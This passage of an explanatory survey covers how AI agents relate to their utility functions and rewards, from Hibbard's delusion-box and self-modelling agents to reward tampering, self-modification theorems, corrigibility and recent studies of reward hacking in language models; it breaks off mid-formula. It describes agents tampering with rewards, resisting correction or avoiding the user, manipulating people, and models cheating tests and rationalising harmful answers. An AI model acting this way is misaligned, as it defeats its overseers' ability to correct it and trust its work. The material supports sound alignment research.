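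Observations therefore help this kind of agent only if they might change what it does. That is usually enough, since false images give the robot no incentive to leave the spill where it is. But a robot that expects no benefit from using its camera will miss events that its model did not predict, such as somebody slipping on the wet floor.

Hibbard acknowledges that he has shown his claim for two examples and has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

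### Finding diamonds in a program

The general form of Hibbard's proposal found some acceptance. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which cites his 2012 paper, assumes that an advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs. It sets aside agents that only maximise reward because they may seize control of their own reward functions and may never become superintelligent.

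The difficulty is connecting the utility function to the model. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, agrees with Hibbard that observations are the wrong basis for a goal, and would judge an agent by what happens in the world. To show how hard this is, Soares uses the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems perfectly definite. Diamond consists of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the score is the number of such atoms, added up over time. But the agent's model is a program, and somebody has to specify which parts of it represent carbon atoms.

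A good model of a world with diamonds probably has some part that corresponds to atoms. But if the model is based on quantum mechanics, the correspondence may be complicated and have many borderline cases. Soares calls this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things a model treats as existing. He considers the problem unsolved.

Matching the designers' description to the wrong part of the model would be worse than finding no match. If the designers describe a spill with photographs, at least two parts of the robot's model might fit every photograph: whether there is coffee on the floor, and whether there is a brown patch in the camera image. If the agent picks the brown patch, its utility is the camera utility again, and it goes back to using the rug. Hibbard's coin-toss agent avoids this mistake partly because it tried its delusion box during training. Without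 that experience, o and s would always have been equal, and a model that treated them as a single variable would have been shorter.

Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the world to write descriptions flexible enough to match the agent's learned model. For the cleaning robot, they could add examples of coffee under rugs and of brown patches that are only shadows. These examples should prevent the confusions that the designers think of. Writing such descriptions also seems easier for floors, which any useful model of an office must represent, than for John Smith's health, where people disagree about borderline cases.

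### Learning the utility function from examples

Designers could instead let the agent learn the utility function along with the model. To write the function by hand, they would need to know how the finished model will represent floors, and the more capable the agent, the less likely they are to understand its model. They could show the agent many situations with a score for each and have it learn a rule for scoring new ones. An agent that plans in a complicated world probably needs such a rule anyway, because the futures it imagines don't include rewards. Chess is easier because its rules define a win and a program can recognise one.

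Designers can correct a learned utility function later by supplying more examples, and if the agent learns the function by the same methods as its model, the function may cope with new situations about as well as the model does. However, a planning agent searches for the situations with the highest scores, including any that the function scores too highly by mistake. Suppose that the robot correctly values mopping at 0.8. It also considers 10 strange plans that are really worth 0, and has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly valuing each of them at 1. The chance that it prefers one of them to mopping is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With 100 strange plans, the chance is about 87 per cent, so considering more of these plans makes the robot more likely to choose a worthless one.

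An agent with a badly mistaken utility function can still pursue its mistaken goal consistently, so it will not necessarily act confusedly and do little damage.

### When the model changes

Even a correct match may not last, because a learning agent sometimes replaces its model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It has learned classical physics, so it defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, its utility function no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

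A reward-based agent avoids the problem because changing its model does not change the rewards it receives. This is an advantage of defining utility by observations, although new sensors could remove this advantage. De Blanc still rejects this solution because the agent may manipulate the reward signal.

He proposes translating the old utility function into the new model. Suppose that each model has a finite number of states. A map φ takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with a probability for each. If U is the old utility function, a new state s gets the utility U(φ(s)), averaged over the possible old states. A second map, written φ⁻¹, goes in the opposite direction. For every action x, the two maps should make

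T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probabilities of what follows action x in the old and new models. On the right-hand side, one translates a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of the action with the old model, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the two models exchanged, and corresponding states should lead to similar observations. De Blanc's program searches for the two maps that make the total mismatch as small as possible.

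He tested it on an agent in a corridor that can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent's goal is to stand at the right end. It believes the corridor has four places, then discovers that it has five. The program found several imperfect solutions, and the second column below shows the map from the best of ten runs. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing second from the left.

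| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility, right end | Utility, second from left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method preserves the original goal, as one would hope, but it can also create values that nobody chose. Under the other goal, it makes the middle of the corridor half as good as the second place, although the designers might reasonably say the middle is worth nothing.

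De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires the agent's sensors and possible actions to stay the same. He mainly hoped to interest other people in the problem.

An agent could avoid the crisis by always keeping its original concepts. If it can consider only models built from atoms, it will explain quantum experiments with some elaborate arrangement of atoms, and its utility function will still apply. But the explanation may be so awkward that the agent predicts badly, and the atoms in it may no longer correspond to what the designers meant by "atoms".

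When Hibbard's agent learns a new model, it matches the original description to that model again. This works well if the designers described a clean floor with photographs, because photographs of floors look the same whichever theory of physics is true. A description in terms of atoms would be more likely to fail when the model changes. With either kind of description, a successful match to one model does not guarantee a successful match to the next.

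### When the model is wrong

A model-based utility function can be only as accurate as the model. Hibbard replies that an inaccurate model causes simpler failures than wireheading. This is a good reply for errors that lead to false predictions, since the agent will detect them and can correct its model, but not for errors about which states are good. If a robot's model classes a sticky floor as clean, the robot can predict every footstep and camera image correctly and still leave the floor sticky.

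An agent might also raise its utility by giving itself misleading evidence. Hibbard's book defines a utility function with two arguments, u(hₘ, h), that can prevent this. The agent learns its model from the history hₘ and uses that model to judge a possible future history h. If hₘ is the history up to now, the agent gains nothing by planning to acquire a false model later, because it judges the plan by its current model.

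But designers also want the agent to adopt better models as it learns, and its utility function will change with its models. Hibbard recognises that an agent maximising its present utility function may calculate that future updates will make it pursue something else, and may therefore try to remove them.

### Corrupting the people who judge

Hibbard doubts that people can write down their values accurately. In his book, he therefore proposes that the agent learn a model of every person and ask the modelled people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1. The agent's utility is the average rating. The agent questions the modelled people in ordinary language, so nobody has to find "health" or "happiness" inside the model.

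These people are part of the world the agent acts on, so it could change them to raise the ratings. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator. He admits that his 2001 proposal, in which AI would learn from human expressions of happiness, had this flaw. An agent might alter people so that they looked happier.

His solution adds a third argument to the utility function, u(hₘ, hₓ, h′). As before, hₘ is the history from which the agent learns its model and h′ is the future to judge. The new argument, hₓ, fixes the time at which the judges live. If hₓ is the present, the agent shows a simulation of the future to a model of each person as he or she is now. Suppose that the cleaning robot can either mop or put a drug in the office coffee that makes everyone delighted with everything:

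| Plan | Rating by people after the plan | Rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Drug the coffee | 1 | 0.1 |

When present judges rate the possible futures, the robot mops. This solution requires the model to predict correctly how people would react to futures they have never seen, and the simulation must reveal what is wrong with those futures. If the drugged staff simply looked cheerful, present judges might rate that future highly.

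Hibbard counts a dead person's rating as 0 so that the agent doesn't raise the average by killing people who give low ratings. Suppose four people rate a future at 0.8 and a fifth rates it at 0.1, for an average of 0.66. If the agent left dead people out of the average, killing the fifth person would raise it to 0.8. With the dead person's rating counted as 0, the average would fall to 0.64.

He does not want to keep the same judges forever, because people's values develop, and he thinks few of us would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today. The designers should therefore update the judges periodically. An agent that maximises the ratings of today's judges may try to prevent this, for the same reason it may try to prevent updates to its model.

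### Agents that model themselves

Hibbard's self-modelling agents, which he first described in 2014 and revised in his book, are meant to remove this conflict. They also address a practical problem. An agent with limited computing power cannot plan by working out what it would do with more, because it lacks the power to do the calculation, so it has no good way to judge whether to add a processor.

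The self-modelling agent learns from its past instead of searching through possible futures. At time t it gives each earlier action, taken at step i, the value

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i) uₜ) / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

The numerator is the discounted utility that followed the action. Dividing by the denominator scales this total up to what an endless series would give, so that recent actions can be compared with older ones. If γ is 0.9 and the utility has been 0.6 at each of three steps, the numerator is 1.626 and the denominator is 0.271. The value is 6, the same as for a utility of 0.6 at every step forever.

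The agent then learns a second model, which predicts these values from its actions, and chooses the next action with the highest predicted value. If extra processors have led to higher values before, it can learn to acquire more of them. Hibbard compares this to chess programs, where the known relationship between search depth and playing strength lets people estimate how well an improved program will play before building it.

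The utilities in the formula come from the people alive just before each action, as the agent's model represented them at that time. Both the people and the model therefore change from one action to the next, and the agent learns to predict the results of a procedure that includes these changes. Hibbard argues that the agent then has no reason to remove the changes.

Hibbard adds a filter to stop the agent from learning to manipulate people. It compares how people before the action and people at later times would rate the same events. The strictest version gives the action a value of 0 if people at any later time would rate the events higher than people before the action would. This would penalise the drugged coffee, but also a robot that laid a carpet people came to like. Hibbard offers two looser versions, one that tests the average change and one that tests the trend over time, and leaves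 the choice to the designer.

Hibbard notes that this agent resembles the DeepMind system that learned Atari games, except that its utility comes from modelled human values rather than rewards sent by the environment. The resemblance brings back the problem of self-delusion. Suppose the robot switches on a delusion box for the first time, without knowing what it does. Hibbard's formula scores the action with the model the robot had just before it. That model does not include the box, so the robot will probably infer from the false images that the floor is clean. The action gets a high value and passes the filter, since nobody's values have changed. The robot will score later uses of the box with models that may include its effects, but by then it has also learned that high utility followed switching it on.

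## Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

A robot that computes its own utility does not need a reward button, but its utility function is a program on its own processor. If the robot can edit that program, it could replace the room utility with a function that returns 1 whatever happens to the floor. It would then have the maximum utility at every step without mopping again. Computing utility inside the agent would seem to make tampering easier than it was with the button.

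The usual answer is that the robot uses its current utility function to decide whether to make the change. The room utility gives a low score to a future in which nobody mops, even if the robot would be satisfied with that future once it arrived. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it.

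### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard proved a version of this claim in his 2012 paper. His agent follows a policy, and each choice it makes has two parts. After history h, the policy π selects an action a′ and also the policy π′ that the agent will follow from then on:

π(h) = (a′, π′)

An agent that leaves itself alone selects the same policy every time. An agent that rewrites its utility function is, in effect, selecting a policy that suits the new function. The value of a policy is

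v(π, h) = u(h) + γ v(π′, ha′)

v(π, ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) v(π, hao)

This is the recursion from ordinary planning, except that it follows the policy the agent will have after each change. It calculates every utility with u, the agent's current utility function. Hibbard's agent, π*, chooses the action and next policy that together have the highest value.

Proposition 4 says that π* always has an action that lets it select itself again, and that it will do so. Hibbard makes three assumptions. The discount factor γ is the same at every step, so the agent ranks plans the same way later as it did earlier. Nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program, which excludes the threats that turned Ring and Orseau's reward-based agent into a survival agent. Finally, the agent changes its policy only if the new one is strictly better, since Hibbard sees no reason for it to change otherwise.

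The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching to another policy π′ is worth strictly more than keeping π*. Then for some next observation, following π′ is worth more than following π*. The history up to that point is the same for both, so π′ can be worth more only if it selects something better next. But π* already selects whatever has the highest value under the same utility function, so π′ cannot select anything better.

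Hibbard argues that the proposition does not prevent the agent from improving its model of the world, because the agent does not judge a better model by using the old one to look ahead. It learns the model from its history, and this learning is already part of how the agent works. He also thinks that agents may want to add computing power or better sensors, which his formulas do not cover.

### Hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents

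Hibbard's result depends on the agent scoring the future with its present utility function and correctly predicting what it would do after a change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines what happens if a designer gets either part wrong. The agents in the paper can choose a new utility function at every step, along with an ordinary action. Most machines would be less able to change themselves, but an agent that keeps its goals when it could make any change should also keep them when it has fewer options.

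"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" defines three agents. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent uses its present function, but assumes that changing itself won't affect how it chooses actions later. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts how it would act after a change.

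Suppose the cleaning robot has the room utility, mopping keeps this utility at 0.8 per step, and γ is 0.9. If the robot keeps its utility function, its total discounted utility is 0.8/(1 − 0.9) = 8. It could instead mop for one more step while setting its utility function to a constant 1. All actions would then be equally good by the new function, so suppose the robot stands still and the room utility falls to 0.1.

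| Agent | Function that scores later steps | Expected behaviour after the rewrite | Value of no rewrite | Value of rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Makes no difference | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Goes on mopping | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stands still | 8 | 1.7 |

The hedonistic robot expects a utility of 1 at every step after the rewrite, or 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, so it rewrites itself. The realistic robot expects 0.8 from the last step of mopping and 0.1 from each step after that, for a total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.7, so it leaves its utility function unchanged. The ignorant robot is indifferent, although the rewrite would ruin the floor.

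Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent:

- For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal after every history, and its value is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible.
- For an ignorant agent, two policies that do the same things in the world have the same value even if one of them includes a disastrous self-modification.
- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions, as judged by its original utility function.

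The theorem about realistic agents improves on Proposition 4. Under Hibbard's rule, an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement, so even the ignorant robot, which rates both options at 8, would not rewrite itself. An agent without that rule might rewrite itself when the options tie. Everitt and colleagues show that however the realistic agent breaks ties, it will make only harmless changes, such as replacing its code with a faster version that behaves in essentially the same way. Designers therefore don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function, and such a penalty could easily forbid useful changes too.

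The guarantee covers only situations the agent reaches. The agent might adopt a policy that would make it act badly after some history, as long as that history never occurs.

The paper calls the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because their value formula is expected utility under the original utility function. The theorems are more useful as a warning about the alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a chess program plays through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 by typing a command. A hedonistic program types the command, after which the only threat to its utility is somebody reversing the change. A realistic program predicts that its later self would no longer try to win, so it keeps playing chess.

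A realistic program could still alter the software that reports the results of its games. If its utility function is the latest reward, it will protect that function and send itself false rewards. The cleaning robot with the button utility would likewise resist changes to its goal and keep holding down the button. Protecting a utility function is useful only if the function is already a good one.

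The theorem also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and knows what each modification will do. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails without perfect rationality. They consider agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model or discount the future incorrectly. Self-modification can make these agents' performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals can gradually lose them. For example, if each rewrite reduced a robot's performance by 5 per cent, only about 36 per cent would be left after 20 rewrites. A realistic formula may therefore give little protection to a machine that rewrites itself often and makes small mistakes.

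### Tampering with the function or its inputs

Most reinforcement learning systems get their reward from a program that somebody else wrote, but the same problem arises if the agent can access that program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter, Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna distinguish two ways an agent can interfere with its reward. An agent tampers with the reward function if it improperly changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback that people use to train the rule. It tampers with the inputs if it feeds false information to an unchanged rule.

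Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run any program by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to rewrite its score, which would be tampering with the reward function. A self-driving car would be tampering with the function's inputs if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination. An agent that finds a state the designers mistakenly gave a high reward is doing neither, because the function and its inputs are working as built.

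Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a small grid in which an agent earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares at a time. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special square, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. An agent that maximises reward covers all four squares in its view with fake diamonds and then walks to the goal area.

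In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can prevent this. In the grid, it could give reward only if the agent moves one step up, one step to the right and stops, which is the best way to deliver a real diamond. But a designer who knew the right moves could just program them. Hibbard's more practical remedy is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world.

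Neither remedy prevents an agent from tampering with its reward function. A reward function can penalise tampering only while it is in use, and an agent that replaces it then receives its reward from the replacement.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

For this problem, Everitt and colleagues adopt an idea that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite themselves. A standard agent chooses its actions to maximise the sum of

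R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t and Θₜ is whatever reward function is in place by then. Under current-reward-function optimisation, an agent planning at time k instead maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The agent imagines possible futures and scores them all with its current reward function. This works because a reward function is a program that the agent can run on an imagined situation. The agent has no similar program for finding out what its camera would show in every possible state of the world, so input tampering needs a different remedy.

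Everitt and colleagues check whether an agent has a reason to tamper by drawing a causal influence diagram, a network with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward it maximises. Even when such a path exists, the agent may not have a reason, depending on the details.

A standard agent's action can affect the next reward function, which directly affects the next reward. Scoring plans with the current reward function removes this direct path but leaves a longer one. The next reward function determines what the agent will do next, which changes the world, and the agent scores the result with its current function. So the agent may still have an incentive to control its future reward function to control its own future behaviour.

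An agent's reward function can change between steps, so its later actions may conflict with its earlier ones. For instance, it may push rocks into a goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. This is called time-inconsistency (TI), and agents can handle it in two ways. A TI-considering agent predicts these changes in behaviour when it plans, as the realistic agent does. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its future actions, even though later reward functions will determine them.

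### Rocks, diamonds and a user

A second grid shows the difference. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

Θ(diamond) × diamonds in the area + Θ(rock) × rocks in the area

Each reward parameter Θ is either 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function starts out reversed, with 1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares let the agent itself reverse the sign of either number.

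Suppose that there are two rocks and one diamond, all of which fit in the goal area. Once each agent has finished pushing, it earns the following at each step:

| Agent | What it does | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

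The TI-considering agent leaves the numbers unchanged, as its designers hoped, but for the same reason it also avoids the only person who could correct them. By the user's standards, it does even worse than the agent that tampers with them.

The TI-ignoring agent does well partly because of where the user is standing. It has no reason to avoid or look for the user, so if the user's square were in a far corner, the agent would presumably collect the rocks.

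These results assume that people and other machines do not react to the content of the agent's reward function. If they did, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The results also assume that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is installed. For the TI-considering agent, changes to the function must also carry no information about what will happen in the world. Otherwise, the agent might change its function just to learn something from how the user reacts. Everitt and colleagues expect that many real situations will not fully satisfy these conditions.

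### The cost of protecting a goal

The cleaning robot faces the same problem if its designers discover a mistake. Suppose they want to replace the room utility with a function that also values tidy desks. After the update, the robot would mop less, and the room utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 per step. A realistic robot values the update at 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.3, compared with 8 for keeping its present function. It would give up as much as 2.7 units of utility to stop the update.

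The robot judges the new function by the old one, so it cannot tell from these numbers that the new function is an improvement. It rejects the designers' correction for the same reason it rejected a constant utility of 1. An agent that accepts correction is called corrigible, and a realistic agent is not corrigible by default.

The 2016 paper mentions two related problems. The first, which Hibbard recognised, is that an agent may try to stop its utility function from changing as it learns. The second is that an agent designed to explore by occasionally trying random actions may remove that part of its program, because such exploration usually lowers its expected utility.

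### Designs that accept correction

The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction because it does not consider how a new reward function would change its behaviour. The ignorant agent also ignores this effect, which the 2016 paper treats as a defect because such an agent may damage itself. Whether it is a defect depends on who is likely to change the function, since an agent that doesn't resist its designers doesn't resist a stranger or a software fault either. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

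Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, may be naturally TI-ignoring because it estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards. Some versions of SARSA, another common algorithm, may be naturally TI-considering because they base their estimates on what the agent actually does next.

A TI-ignoring agent also can't prepare for a correction it has good reason to expect, but two other designs can. A direct learning agent is a value learner that treats what the user says or does as evidence about the intended reward function. In the grid, if it knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects the diamond. A counterfactual agent, like the one that had to choose between banking and medicine, follows the goal it would have had under a default policy. If the default is to walk to the user and stay there, the agent can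 predict that the user would have corrected the numbers, so it collects the diamond.

Under similar assumptions, either agent has an incentive to influence the feedback or the reward function only as a way to get better information about its goal. Designers usually want this, but such an agent could still interrogate the user by force.

Both agents may also ignore the user's corrections, but for different reasons. Like other value learners, the direct learning agent relies on its designers for a rule that interprets feedback. If they get the rule wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The counterfactual agent does not need this rule, but it has to learn how the user would have behaved in a situation that never occurred. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the default policy. For example, if the cleaning robot's default policy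 is to stand still, it could ignore a correction for throwing away an important letter, because the user would not have made that correction if the robot had stood still. Both designs can also require a lot of computing power.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An agent could learn its goal by one of these methods while ignoring how changes to the learning process would affect its future behaviour. It would then anticipate ordinary corrections but would not resist if the user replaced the whole process, for instance with one that always returns the current reward function. The user would still have to notice that the learning had gone wrong.

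If an agent computes utility from a learned model, changes to the model can also change what the agent prefers. Suppose a robot's model represents 90 per cent confidence that the floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that still treats the first number as the probability of a clean floor would favour dirty floors. A TI-considering robot may therefore try to prevent changes to its model, or ensure its utility function changes to match. A TI-ignoring robot would have no reason to interfere with the training, and would start preferring dirty floors unless its designers had also updated the utility function.

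## What reward does in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The agents in the previous sections have an identifiable utility function, even if they have learned or rewritten it, but a language model (a neural network that produces text) has no such part. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems and helping users. This second stage depends on rewards, but the finished model does not necessarily seek them.

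### One training step

Suppose that a developer is training a model to fix bugs in programs. One step of training works like this:

1. The model receives a prompt x, which describes a bug, and writes an answer a.
2. A grader outside the model gives the answer a score r. The grader may be a set of tests, another language model, or a reward model, which is a network that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer.
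3. An algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text.

The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt x, and ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction of change that makes this answer more likely. α scales the change, and b is a baseline, such as the average of recent scores. The model becomes more likely to repeat an answer that scores above the baseline and less likely to repeat one that scores below it.

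A model with a single weight, θ, has two possible answers when asked to fix a bug. It can repair the bug, or it can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected results. It cheats with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is about 0.12 if θ starts at −2. Suppose the model happens to cheat, passes every test and scores 1. With a learning rate of α = 1 and a baseline of b = 0.4, θ increases by 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.53, and the probability of cheating rises to 0.19. Next time, the model honestly tries to repair the bug, fails a test and scores 0. That makes honest repair less likely, so the probability of cheating rises again, to 0.20.

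On average, these changes move the weights in the direction that increases the expected score. The expected score is Σ π(a | x) r(a), summed over answers, and its gradient is Σ π(a | x) r(a) ∇ log π(a | x), which is the average of REINFORCE's changes when α is 1. The baseline drops out of the average because the probabilities always add up to 1. The training algorithm can therefore fairly be described as optimising for reward.

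The model usually does not observe the score r, which appears in the algorithm that changes the weights but not in the prompt or anything else the model reads. When people use the model after training, there is normally no score at all. A coding agent may see that its tests have passed, but this is only evidence about the score a grader would give. Taken literally, u(h) = r cannot describe such a model, because its history h contains no r. Language models also continue to fix bugs when they receive no rewards, whereas a reward-based agent would then have no reason to prefer one answer to another.

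A common variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer the same prompt several times and uses the group's average score as the baseline. If every answer gets the same score, r − b is 0 for all of them and the scores do not change the weights. A constant reward of 1 is the best possible outcome for AIXI, but it gives this algorithm nothing to learn from.

### Turner's argument

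In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward will probably not become the main goal of agents trained by reinforcement learning. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing its task without reward. The cleaning robot with the button utility is a reward optimiser by this definition. Turner proposes calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys.

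His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button will make it press the button more often in future. But this is a reason to press it only if the robot already cares about the button, and so far training has strengthened only its tendency to deal with rubbish. If it wants rubbish in bins, it has a reason not to press the button, since a robot that spends its time pressing buttons leaves rubbish on the floor. A realistic agent protects its utility function for the same reason.

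Turner also denies that a reward function describes how good different outcomes are. For example, a trainer may give a beginner robot a point for touching a piece of rubbish because of the behaviour this strengthens, even though nobody values the touching itself.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals that reproduced successfully, but most animals do not aim at reproductive success itself. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then a robot that seeks reward, one that seeks the place and one that seeks red objects will all score the same.

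Another objection is that certain learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs do not hold for real agents, because real agents cannot try everything. If the conditions held for people, anybody would eventually cross the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. He agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but sees no reason to think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

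### How training could still produce score-seekers

Turner limits his argument to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust an agent's behaviour without using a model of the world to plan. Critics reply that this leaves out many capable agents, including people and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. A program that searches possible futures for the highest predicted reward is, by design, aiming at something very close to reward.

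The critics' second reply concerns language models. The rubbish robot had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, but a language model's pretraining text covers reinforcement learning, graders and benchmarks, so the model may reason about its grader as soon as reinforcement learning begins. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He has since accepted that such pretraining makes reward-seeking more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser by itself.

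Training on many kinds of task could have a similar effect. Looking for exits helps only in mazes, but working out what the grader rewards also helps in poetry and programming. Flawed graders add to this advantage. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 tasks, and the grader rewards the intended answer in 950 and a shortcut in the other 50. A model that always does what its developers intended scores 950, while one that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores 1,000. Turner's point about the red object no longer applies, because the two motives lead to different rewards.

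If developers corrected every grader, both models would score 1,000. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that training could not then remove the score-seeking model, because that model would never do anything that lost points. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) warned that more capable systems trained like today's could learn to act deceptively to receive higher reward.

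According to these replies, score-seeking is possible but not inevitable. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument that an advanced agent would investigate the source of its reward also applies only if the agent already cares about reward.

### Why a model cheats

People use the term "reward hacking" both for exploiting a flawed grader and for pursuing reward as a goal. A model that returns the expected results without fixing the bug has exploited a flawed grader, but the same code could have several causes. Training may simply have made this kind of code more likely, as in the numerical example, where the model had no concept of a score. The model may think the user wants the tests to pass. Or it may want a high score, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as preventing changes to its weights.

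In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on programming tasks that it could cheat on. They then tested it on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest answer can pass. On one set of these problems, the rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. They repeated the experiment with models first trained to follow written rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation. These models learned to cheat too, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce the cheating.

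However, the rule-trained models cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on short writing tasks, such as a thank-you note whose grader counts words like "grateful". If reinforcement learning had given them a strong general desire for high scores, one would expect it to show up there too. This is weak evidence for Turner's account, in which reward strengthens particular behaviour in particular situations.

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a certain style. After 60 training steps, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of such requests, up from 8 per cent. The rule-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then and almost caught up after 120 steps. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, they first reasoned that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this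 way in 34 per cent of its harmful answers. Reward changed the rule-trained models' behaviour, but they justified that behaviour in terms of their rules. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of what caused its answer, but these transcripts do not show that the models were pursuing reward.

Learning to reward hack can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) likewise reports that misalignment rose clearly when models began to reward hack, with no such increase in runs where they never learned to.

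The same paper tested inoculation prompts, which present cheating during training as acceptable behaviour. Models trained with these prompts learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were very close to those of models that had never cheated, and lower than those of models that learned to cheat without the prompts. Training rewarded cheating in both cases, so the rewards alone do not explain the difference. What a model learns from a reward seems to depend partly on how the prompt describes the behaviour that earned it. Training models beforehand on invented documents about cheating did not have the same protective effect, even though the models then said far more often that cheating was compatible with good behaviour.

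### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If a model cares about its grader's judgement, it should behave differently when it comes to believe that the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used this idea to distinguish score-seeking from other motives.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described what the grader rewarded. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to do what users wanted because it thought graders would reward that. In early trials, a model that learned that one authority preferred a coding style sometimes inferred that others preferred it too, so the final documents described a second authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, as preferring the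 opposite.

For a feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, the researchers trained two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers f and the other authority D opposes it, and the other copy learned the reverse. The result is the gap

R(G for, D against) − R(G against, D for)

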